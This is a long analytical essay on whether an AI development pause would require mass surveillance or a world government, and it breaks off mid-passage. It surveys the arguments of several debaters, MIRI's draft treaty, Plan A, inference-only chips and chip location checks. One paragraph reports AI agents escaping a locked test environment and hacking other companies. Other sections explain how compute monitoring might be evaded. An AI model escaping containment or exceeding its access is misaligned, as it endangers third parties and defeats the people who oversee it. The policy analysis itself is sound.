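Matthew Barnett, a participant who studied trends in AI, worried less about a short pause than about one that nobody could end. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent, defining such a pause as legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. Legislators might choose this openly, or regulators might make the rules so strict that they amounted to a ban. A temporary pause might also continue past its planned end. Germany's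 moratorium on nuclear power after the Fukushima accident of 2011 was meant to last three months but became part of a plan to close every plant. Barnett thought an AI pause would tend to continue too, because no one could prove a new system safe, and because companies might use the better chips available after a long pause to make a sudden and alarming leap.

Barnett then argued that any country that broke the agreement could become enormously rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined. He compared this with tax havens, which persist although most governments would gain from eliminating them, and expected the temptation to be much greater with AI. He concluded that making every country comply for long enough would probably require a world government, and that creating one might mean going to war with the countries that refused to join.

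In the last step of his argument, Barnett used an estimate of the human brain's computing power to argue that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation), which cost about $1 million in 2023. This was a forecast about future methods, since GPT-4 had probably used about twenty times as much computing without reaching human level. He expected the cost to keep falling. The price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945, so if a ban on making chips raised prices tenfold, continued progress in hardware could cancel the increase within a decade. Better methods might cut the cost even faster. One study of computer vision had found that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months.

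Such a rate would make Yudkowsky's falling cap harder to enforce over time. Suppose governments began with a limit of 10^25 FLOP and halved it every nine months to keep up with better methods. After ten years the limit would be about 10^21 FLOP, an amount of computation that a single H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, could perform in about a month. Inspectors who had begun by monitoring a few hundred large buildings would then have to account for individual chips.

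A halt would probably slow this process, because researchers could no longer test their ideas on ever-larger models. Barnett answered that progress in methods comes mostly from small-scale experiments and published ideas, so a ban on large training runs would not stop it. To stop it, he thought, governments would probably need an unprecedented worldwide monitoring apparatus and police who suppressed what people ordinarily regard as free speech. Such a pause would limit the pursuit of knowledge, which is what Joy meant by relinquishment in the full sense.

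Barnett concluded that a global police state was "plausibly the only way" to sustain a pause for more than a few decades, and said he was uncertain even of that. He illustrated such a regime with the "freedom tags" from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), so the model he acknowledged was Bostrom's and not one from Joy's critics. He also worried that the damage would outlast the pause, as communist rule had lasting effects on the political culture of eastern Germany. But he did not accuse supporters of a pause of wanting any of this. He agreed that an AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state if it was clearly imminent, though he did not think the evidence was strong enough.

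He argued that the need for a world government should make readers think less of the proposal, whether they took it as a reason to think an indefinite pause infeasible or as a measure of the harm that trying for one would do. Both readings are fair, but they cannot both apply in full to the same outcome. If countries never agree to a world government, the pause collapses and no police state results. Someone who expects this should count the harm of a failed attempt, which might include a war, but leave out most of the harm of permanent oppression.

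Alexander expected the attempt to fail quietly and thought it "silly to worry about world dictatorships", because the usual way treaties fail is that countries don't sign them or don't keep them. In his view, people who dislike AI might support a ban, but not once it interfered with their laptops and gaming computers or required them to give up national sovereignty. He added that California had all but banned the building of houses, which people a century ago would have thought impossible without a ruthlessly competent police state. The example shows that ordinary regulation can stop a great deal, but a training run on a few chips in a spare room would be much easier to miss than a house under construction.

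Alexander thought even drastic restrictions on computing could delay transformative AI only from about 2040 to 2070, and that most debaters regarded a pause as necessarily temporary. If so, the police state Barnett warned of would arrive, if ever, towards the end of the period most supporters had in mind. His argument, though strong against a permanent ban, is weak against one meant to last ten years, unless he is right that such a ban would not end on time.

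### Belrose and the risk of permanent tyranny

Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, thought that a pause would probably fail and could be worse if it succeeded. She predicted that illegal laboratories would rent computers in countries outside the pause, that the least cautious researchers would move to companies based there, and that enforcement would get harder every year as hardware became smaller and cheaper. She also feared that the world authority needed to enforce a global moratorium would greatly increase the risk of "permanent tyranny", which she counted as an existential catastrophe. Readers kept treating these as one argument, so she added a note that each was reason enough to oppose a pause.

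Stated this way, the two parts of the charge are consistent, which they often were not in 2000. Belrose also estimated a roughly 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny if a global pause succeeded, and only a 1 or 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, even a pause that removed all the risk from AI would be worthwhile only if that risk was more than 30 or 40 per cent. Yudkowsky, who expects everyone to die if development continues, could accept her estimate of tyranny and still want the moratorium. Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, which would be too low to justify a pause given her estimate of tyranny, but he thought the danger of tyranny was negligible.

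David Manheim, who favoured a regulator for advanced models and a negotiated international agreement, challenged Belrose's estimate of the risk of tyranny. He asked whether she was imagining a new world body with military powers to stop the production of GPUs, or an ordinary treaty under which several countries inspect one another. She replied that she gave some weight to the ordinary treaty but thought a pause would very likely need global governance, and that most of her estimated risk came from that scenario. Her figure therefore depends largely on a claim that is more about verification than politics, namely that a treaty with inspections would not be enough.

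Manheim's main evidence was the record of nuclear controls. He wrote that opponents of non-proliferation could have made the same argument about tyranny, yet countries had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a world government like the one in Orwell's 1984. Gerald Monroe, another participant, drew the opposite lesson, because the great powers had built enormous arsenals before they agreed to limit anything. When Monroe denied that any powerful and profitable technology had been banned in the past 150 years, Manheim cited ozone-depleting chemicals and human cloning. The ozone example is strong, but cloning is a weaker one, since the United Nations declaration on it is not binding and few companies were counting on it for profit. Manheim later admitted that Monroe had persuaded him a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had thought.

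The nuclear comparison is a counterexample to the claim that any worldwide control of a dangerous technology leads to tyranny. It doesn't refute Barnett's argument, though, because enriching uranium still takes a substantial plant after eighty years of progress, while he expects the equivalent facility for AI to shrink until it fits in a house.

### A crackdown on companies

The writer Brian Chau made the bluntest version of the charge in 2023. In *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, he presented a paper by people connected with effective altruism as proof that they had independently concluded that "total authoritarianism" was necessary to prevent an AI catastrophe. That paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, recommends safety standards for the most capable models, requirements that their developers register and report to regulators, and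 a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licences. It does not propose a pause or a totalitarian state. The standards would include assessing a model's risks before release, letting outsiders examine it, and watching for new dangers afterwards.

The paper's three main concerns were that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that models spread easily. Chau read these as attacks on freedom, as other words for innovation, for building on existing work, and for the constitutional right to share software. The last point has some force, since a rule against publishing a model restricts what people may share. But a government can restrict some publications without becoming totalitarian, as the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons shows.

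He also conceded much of the case against his title, writing that the plan targeted AI and hardware companies and "at least doesn't include normal users", and that legislators, voters or courts could still stop it. A plan that they can stop is not authoritarian, let alone totalitarian. His more plausible worry was that a regulator that controlled the companies could later use them to censor or otherwise attack individuals, as he believed had happened with social media. This would not require inspectors to watch the public, because the companies already hold their users' conversations.

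### Thiel and Bostrom

By 2025 some proposals had become more ambitious. The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement. Neither condition has a deadline, so the ban could last for decades, which is the case Barnett had warned about.

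Peter Thiel, the investor who cofounded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, gave the objection a religious form. In June 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that people's usual answer to existential risks is a single world government, which for AI would mean controlling all the computers and logging every keystroke. He identified the future tyrant with the Antichrist of Christian prophecy, who he said would take power by talking endlessly about catastrophe. According to recordings described by the Washington Post, he named Yudkowsky as an example of such a figure in private lectures in San Francisco that autumn. Thiel had earlier been a major donor to Yudkowsky's institute.

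Logging every keystroke goes far beyond the GPU tracking that Yudkowsky had asked for. Barnett's argument about falling costs could explain how one would lead to the other, but Thiel mainly feared that frightened people would hand over power regardless of whether the danger was real or the ban worked. Peter Trei had made a smaller version of this prediction about Joy's essay in March 2000. Douthat pointed out that a tyrant might find Thiel's own investments in surveillance and military technology very useful. His point suggests that a future world state would not need to build its tools in the name of AI safety, though it does not refute Thiel's prediction.

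Nick Bostrom raised the objection in two sentences of a 2026 paper on the optimal timing of superintelligence. His list of ways a pause could do harm includes the possibility that governments would build a strong control apparatus to enforce it and that the future would shift "in a more totalitarian direction". He did not estimate how likely this was. The same list includes several ways a pause could fail, such as work moving underground or to less cooperative countries, an exemption that pushes AI into the military, and an agreement that some parties secretly break. He also mentioned that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, which was Barnett's starting point.

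One reader who supports a pause dismissed most of the list as straw men. The reader answered the point about totalitarianism by saying that controls on nuclear material and on chemical and biological weapons have not led to global totalitarianism, and that controlling large data centres is no more difficult "right now". The biological example proves little, since the treaty has no inspectors, but the comparison with nuclear and chemical controls is sound, at least for now. The reader also argued that a successful pause would stop progress in chips and methods as well, so no sudden leap would follow when it ended. This makes the pause safer in one way, but it revives the problem of surveillance, because Barnett thought only a police state could stop progress in methods.

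### Sovereignty and the letter of 2026

In late July 2026 the debate moved inside the AI companies, when employees of the leading developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signatories in one version. It warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Since no company or country wanted to slow down alone, it asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

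A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to protect itself. The open letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Fortune, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause, only the ability to pause later with outside support. The full headline of thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*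 makes the same distinction by describing the letter as a call for "being able to" pace the frontier.

Opponents tended to overlook it. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a commentary on the letter, describes an international committee whose members would decide "like Soviet commissars" how much progress to permit. The letter mentions no committee. The commentary's main complaint is that Americans would lose the right to govern themselves while China ignored the rules, as the writer believes it did after the Paris climate agreement. The writer calls a pact with China "unverifiable by its nature" because AI gives off no gas for satellites to detect and inspectors could not check companies across so large a country under an authoritarian government. The writer also suspects that existing companies would use the rules to keep out competitors.

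The claim about inspectors is too strong. China belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors have visited its chemical plants many times. Whether inspectors could learn anything useful about AI is a technical question. The writer's comparison with climate policy is more persuasive, because a treaty's terms can bind one side much more tightly than the other, and better monitoring would not correct that.

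Loss of sovereignty is also a different complaint from Barnett's or Belrose's, although people often make them together. Each could come true without the others:

| Objection | What people would lose | Who raised it | How it could arise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Privacy, and the freedom to study or publish | Barnett, Thiel | One country bans AI training at home and searches everyone's computers |
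| World government | Any refuge from a bad ruler | Barnett, Belrose, Thiel | A global authority controls all chip factories but ignores the public |
| Lost sovereignty | A nation's right to set its own policy | *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* | A treaty lets foreign inspectors visit a few hundred data centres |

The last case is the mildest, and countries have accepted it many times. A government that lets foreign inspectors into its nuclear plants gives up some sovereignty, but it can withdraw from the treaty, as North Korea did. The right to withdraw weakens a ban, but it also helps prevent a world state. Supporters of a permanent halt would be tempted to abolish that right, and if they did, the objection about sovereignty would become the one about world government. Neither objection has much to do with ordinary people's privacy, so showing that a treaty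 would limit American freedom of action does not show that anyone would read Americans' messages.

The most powerful opponents did not raise surveillance either. By September 2026 several chief executives were calling for slower AI development, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) covered the hostile reactions from Washington and Beijing. President Trump objected because of the race with China, and China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Each government seems to have feared losing an advantage to the other more than it feared a world authority that might one day watch its citizens.

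Some supporters wanted to begin without governments. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged AI companies to coordinate among themselves, and called such initiatives "likely the only mechanisms" able to prevent a catastrophe. Such an agreement would need no treaty or world authority, and the companies would mainly have to let someone check their data centres. But it would bind only the companies that joined, so McGinnis's old objection about everyone else would still apply.

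## What would inspectors of an AI halt watch?

Under most detailed plans for an AI halt, inspectors would watch compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Developers also need data and algorithms, but anyone can copy that information as easily as the genome of a virus. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and supply with electricity, and inspectors can look for evidence of each step.

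Very few companies can make the best chips. TSMC of Taiwan produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light machines that only ASML of the Netherlands makes, and ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Two or three firms make most of the special memory that the chips need. China is building its own supply chain and already makes some notable AI chips, but it still needs parts from abroad.

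The largest installations are also hard to hide, particularly from the companies that supply their electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that the leading machine of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained about $7 billion of hardware and needed some 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households. If the trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce.

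Monitoring compute is an excellent way to enforce a halt on the biggest AI projects, but it works much less well on small ones. A halt therefore needs more surveillance if it has to prevent smaller projects.

### The draft agreement of 2025

The strictest of the detailed plans comes from the institute Yudkowsky cofounded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. They acknowledged that neither government was yet willing to sign it.

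Their draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP with approval and under monitoring, and smaller runs without approval. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

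A second rule would bar anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Working at half their maximum speed in a low-precision format, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the monitored range starts, and two years to reach 10^24, where the banned range starts. Someone with a permitted cluster could therefore do a little unapproved training in the monitored range.

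Larger clusters would get there sooner. The times below assume that twice as many chips do the work in half the time, which slightly overstates how fast a cheat could go. The last column gives Scher and colleagues' opinion of how easily governments could find a cluster of each size.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
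| 100 | about 4 months | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | about 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | about 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | about 3 hours | Easy |

The middle row, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, is the awkward case. The cluster would be worth about $30 million at 2025 prices and could break the ban in under two weeks, and satellites and electricity bills might not reveal it. But one such run would probably do no harm, because the draft deliberately sets the limit below the level at which, by its own estimate, a model would be dangerous with 2025 algorithms.

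To find the smaller clusters, governments would require owners to report them and would check the reports against sales records. They could also interview technicians who build data centres, monitor electricity use, protect whistleblowers and send in the police if they suspected smuggling. Each country would have 120 days to gather its covered clusters into declared sites and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days. Moving a chip would require 14 days' notice and permission. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction.

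Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory until it is installed at a declared site. This resembles the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material, except that inspectors can count chips exactly. They would still have to confirm that each installed chip is the one listed in the register.

The 16-chip limit would apply to AI companies, firms that rent out computing power, and any university or business with three eight-chip H100 servers in one building. It would also cover every supercomputer, including those not used for AI, and the data centres of armies and intelligence agencies. Owners of large data centres could keep them where they are, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

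The rule would not cover people with laptops, phones and game consoles, or a hobbyist with a few expensive chips. Under the draft, governments would still have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice anyone assembling a large cluster from loose chips, but buyers would not have to register. The draft also restricts some research, so enforcing it would mean watching researchers as well as chips.

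Inspectors at the declared sites would have to learn what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues suggest continuous monitoring with tamper-proof cameras, resident inspectors, and measurements of electricity, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their work, and inspectors could have some of it rerun to check the declaration. Where no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. As precedents, the draft cites the two government inspectors resident at every American nuclear power plant and the rule that American slaughterhouses may operate only with an inspector present. Unlike those sites, however, a data centre is full of other people's information.

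### Plan A's audited sites

Eight months later *AI 2040*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, introduced Plan A, a scenario they call a recommendation, not a prediction. It includes a much shorter halt than MIRI wants. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) summarises it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and start again in 2040. Monitoring has to begin well before the pause and continue throughout it.

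Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but was giving his own views, described the monitoring in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and track down the existing ones. Most of these are in data centres too large to conceal, and manufacturers' customer records would help to trace the rest. The owners would move the chips to "whitesites", licensed data centres that the other country's auditors could enter. Any data centre that trained AI would publish basic facts such as the size of its training runs, and would have to be able to prove that it was running the code it claimed to run.

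The agreement is meant to be safe even if each side expects the other to cheat as much as it can. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If a government hid the remaining 1.5 per cent and used them to train the most dangerous military AI possible, the project calculates that the government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

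The percentage alone is not very reassuring. If a country had ten million AI chips, 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, enough for a very large training run by the standards of 2026. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Plan A is safe only if the hidden project stays far behind for long enough, and inspectors cannot check the forecasts of AI progress on which this depends.

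*Agreements Have a Clock* also points out that compute keeps growing during a pause even if everyone complies. A country that cheats in the fifth year therefore has more compute than it would have had in the first, and needs less time to pass a frontier that hasn't moved. The other side would get less warning, so inspectors who were quick enough at the start might be too slow later.

### A pause built into the chips

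In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from American, British and Canadian institutions proposed a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, explained the idea to Nautilus.

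To train a model, a computer runs it on examples, measures the errors and adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour. Running a finished model doesn't change the weights. A chip that restricts the operations needed to adjust them can therefore still answer questions efficiently but is of little practical use for training. The most extreme version has the weights of one approved model built into its circuits. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by three of the researchers, says manufacturers already make chips designed for a single model. Few customers want them while new models appear so often, but a pause would remove that drawback.

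This plan could eventually need the least monitoring of the three. If a data centre contained only chips that could not train a frontier model, nobody would have to check whether it was training one, and inspectors could concentrate on chip factories. Until the old chips were gone, though, governments would have to find them, register them and verify how they were used, much as under the other plans.

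Fithian thinks cheating would be difficult because frontier training runs are so large. He says OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, in a Texas data centre larger than New York's Central Park. A cheat would have to do something similar while pretending to use the chips for another purpose. He adds that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI. He also expects businesses to leave a paper trail, because they report expensive computers to the tax authorities to claim deductions. Those records would help inspectors find a company's chips, but a government running a secret programme would have no reason to file them.

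The argument from scale works only for models well beyond Astra. The article in Mint admits that someone who trains a small model on a single computer "may be impossible to detect". It also says that a pause might not last without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips, and its length would depend on how quickly training became more efficient. MIRI's draft would ban training runs perhaps a thousandth the size of Astra's, so the argument would not apply to it. The hardwired pause would be easier to police largely because it would allow far more training.

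The new chips also have a disadvantage that has little to do with surveillance. Holliday said they could be set up to run only approved models. Whoever approved the models would then decide which AI systems the public could use, without reading anybody's messages.

### Alexander's defence

Several people called Plan A's rules an Orwellian dystopia or a global panopticon. Alexander replied later in July 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He pointed out that the plan would mainly require chip factories, large buyers and data centres to register with the government and submit to inspections, as many industries already do.

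Alexander's main comparison is with controlled medicines such as Xanax. American factories and pharmacies that handle them have to register, accept inspections and guard against theft. Alexander, a psychiatrist, finds the rules extremely annoying for doctors and patients, but he doesn't think they have made America a police state, and there are fewer chip factories than Xanax factories. He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries by regulatory burden. These numbers are rough guesses. In a footnote, he says his own first estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, while a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th.

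The comparison is convincing for the factories but less so for the customers. As Alexander mentions, a pharmacy has to record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The database tracks ordinary people's medical treatment, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything. Plan A has no equivalent for people who use chatbots, so its rules may intrude less on private life than the drug rules he cites to defend it.

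Alexander also considered whether someone could avoid the rules by linking many small computers. The machines have to exchange results constantly during training, and slow connections between them waste much of their computing power. He wrote, without giving a source, that the largest successful decentralised run so far had reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and had used AI chips in several places, not phones or laptops. He also cited Plan A, which estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. He thought that even the Chinese government could not assemble so many in secret.

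These figures support Plan A's rules better than MIRI's. Under the assumptions behind the table above, 100,000 H100s running for five months would perform about 10^27 FLOP. A thousandth of that is 10^24, where MIRI's ban begins. Astra's chips were probably faster than H100s, so the figure could be higher. If Alexander's 0.1 per cent is right, people have already done decentralised training at about the scale MIRI wants to prohibit, which helps to explain why its draft would restrict research on such methods.

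Alexander concedes that Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If consumer electronics grew much faster than expected, governments might also have to tax them until manufacturers redesigned the chips so that they could not train AI. He argues that neither measure involves surveillance, since nobody would search people's computers for forbidden models and no one would need a licence for a laptop.

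He finds it odd that the critics ignored rules the Trump administration adopted in January 2026. To sell certain chips to China, manufacturers have to verify who their customers are, make sure those customers verify theirs, certify the security of the buildings and have an independent laboratory test the chips' performance. He also notes that OpenAI already monitors conversations, and that about a dozen of its employees debated whether to tell the authorities about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. Under Plan A, consumer AI services would keep no data about their users' conversations, so users would have more privacy than they do now.

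This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the plan would introduce surveillance into a world without it. It is less helpful on whether the existing surveillance is acceptable, and Alexander himself jokes that people already live in a dystopia. An actual treaty could also easily drop the promise of zero data retention, because neither government needs it to check on the other.

### What inspectors could learn

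How much inspectors would learn depends on what they have to verify. They can check whether a chip is in its rack without learning what it computes. To confirm that a company trained the model it declared, they may need access to the company's code, data and model.

| Check | What it could establish | What else it might reveal | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, seals and resident inspectors | Whether chips are present or switched off | The equipment and layout of the site | Routine at nuclear plants |
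| Measurements of power, heat and network traffic | Clues to what the chips are doing | How busy the company is | Instruments exist, but the evidence is indirect |
| Slow connections between chips | That the chips can run models but not readily train them | Little | Proposed for 2025 training methods |
| Timed signals to a chip | Roughly where it is | The location of the owner's sites | Tested on H100s |
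| Repeating declared work | Whether the operator told the truth | Code, data and models, unless the check is sealed | Proposed |
| Tamper-resistant monitoring on the chip | What the chip is used for, without a visit | Depends on the design | Proposed, with strong versions perhaps two to five years away |

Limiting the speed of connections between chips is probably the check that best balances enforcement with privacy. With the methods of 2025, training requires much more traffic between chips than inference does, so a data centre with slow cables can run a model for the public but is poorly suited to training one. An inspector could test the cables without reading any messages. The check would become weaker if a developer found a way to train with less traffic.

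Repeating declared work gives stronger evidence. Inspectors could rerun a few of the operations an operator had recorded, using machines that both sides trusted, and compare the results. To protect trade secrets, the machines could stay in a sealed room and report only whether the results matched. Fithian told Nautilus that verification tools were still in development and would take some time to become solid, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that the tools needed for Plan A are one or two years away. A treaty that came into force sooner would have to depend more on human inspectors, who could remember any trade secrets they saw.

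The risk to trade secrets is greatest in MIRI's middle category of training runs. The developer would have to show officials all its training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They could not take away files or storage devices, and the site would log their access. But a competent engineer can learn a lot by reading a rival's code, just as Mahley feared a visitor could from the layout of a drug factory. The training data might also include medical records, bank details or classified documents.

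Plan A takes a blunter approach to trade secrets. It would let a company keep its finished model but make it publish the research behind it, which would leave a foreign inspector less to steal but also give that research to the company's rivals. For military data centres, Scher and colleagues would rely more on automatic checks and let in fewer foreigners. This resembles the managed access that chemical companies get, and it has the same weakness, because a government has the best excuse for limiting visits to the places where it would most like to hide something.

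Users would be fairly safe from surveillance as long as inspectors only had to tell training from inference. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could have ignored what people typed. By July 2026 that judgement looked dated, because employees of the leading AI companies were warning that their employers might soon automate AI research. If a finished model can help design its successor, inspectors have to know what users are asking it to do. MIRI's draft was meant to come into force before that happened, and it acknowledges that controls on inference would be more invasive and perhaps unreliable.

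A government could limit such checks to large customers, since a serious research project would use far more compute than someone who wants help with a letter. It could also let software in the data centre scan the conversations and report only suspicious ones. AI companies already do something similar to detect people trying to make biological weapons. But software that examines everyone's messages is mass surveillance, even if no person reads most of them and every chip it runs on is in a properly declared building.

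### The dispute over chip location

The United States has been debating a much simpler check, on the location of advanced chips. Smugglers have moved these chips to China despite American export controls, often through companies in Southeast Asia that relabel them and then disappear. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that put the value of the smuggled chips at $1 billion over three months. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make manufacturers verify where their chips are.

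One way to check a chip's location is to time a message. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which returns a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip can't be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, and it reveals nothing about what the chip is computing.

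In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor. The regulator referred to American calls for chip tracking. Nvidia's chief security officer replied in a blog post the following week that its chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware and should never have them. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning that a government backdoor would also attract hackers.

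A timed signal gives nobody access to the owner's data, so it is not a backdoor in that sense. But it makes a chip serve someone other than its owner, and Chinese officials had no reason to trust Washington's assurance that the signal would do nothing else. Plan A goes much further. The chips would eventually contain cryptographic software that let either government stop them, which is a kill switch. For either government to accept it, the two would have to design it together, and each would have to believe that neither the other nor a hacker could misuse it.

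The industry's technical objections have weakened. In March 2026 its American trade association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that the company could comply. Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. The bill would also let manufacturers use site inspections or sworn statements instead of signals, although signals seem to be the cheapest method and the hardest to evade.

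The politics changed in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his relationship with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that American prosecutors are investigating over alleged smuggling. The board reinstated him 11 days later. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reported that members of both parties demanded tighter controls, and Cotton urged Congress to pass his bill. A week later Nvidia announced that it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own location tracking, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* (The Standard). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according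 to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland). Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

A perfect location check would give inspectors of a halt only part of the information they need. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish between verifying where a chip is, who is using it and what for. A chip can be where it should be, in Malaysia for instance, while a Chinese company rents it over the internet to train a model. Avellar and Grunewald think all three kinds of check could be ready in about a year and could later help monitor international agreements. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures jointly.

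Foster's next proposal may matter more to people worried about surveillance than the present bill, which would let manufacturers locate a diverted chip but not disable it. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, which would have to verify the licence before connecting. The licence would apply to a machine in a data centre, not to a person. Still, it would let the United States decide whether chips may run, as well as know where they are, without any treaty to halt AI.

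## Could the monitoring stay confined to data centres?

Inspectors enforcing an AI halt could leave the public alone as long as dangerous AI needs many chips in one place, as it does now. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of Plan A, say that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that owners could declare. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If this continues, training that now needs a whole building will one day fit in a spare room, and Postrel's inspectors will have a reason to look there.

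This trend, called algorithmic progress, comes from better model designs, training methods and data, and it adds to the gains from cheaper hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates algorithmic progress at about threefold a year, compared with 1.3-fold for the amount of computation a dollar buys. At the threefold rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

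In MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, Scher and colleagues also use the threefold figure, and warn that the size of cluster inspectors must watch would shrink just as fast. The draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside a monitored site, and at that rate the allowance would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those at all, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". They therefore accept much of what Joy's critics said about work that anyone can do at home.

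### How long would one graphics card take?

The draft does not estimate when home computers would become dangerous, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a gamer's graphics card performs 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's ban begins, would take it 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years. If the computation needed for the same capability falls threefold each year, then after five years the card could match that run's capability in 317/3^5 years, or about 1.3 years. After ten years it would need about two days. With a newer card bought for the same money, these times would fall to about four months and three and a half hours.

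Some newer estimates are much faster. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. He works at MIRI and helped to write its draft, and is not the Matthew Barnett who took part in the 2023 debate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. The same card would then need the following times:

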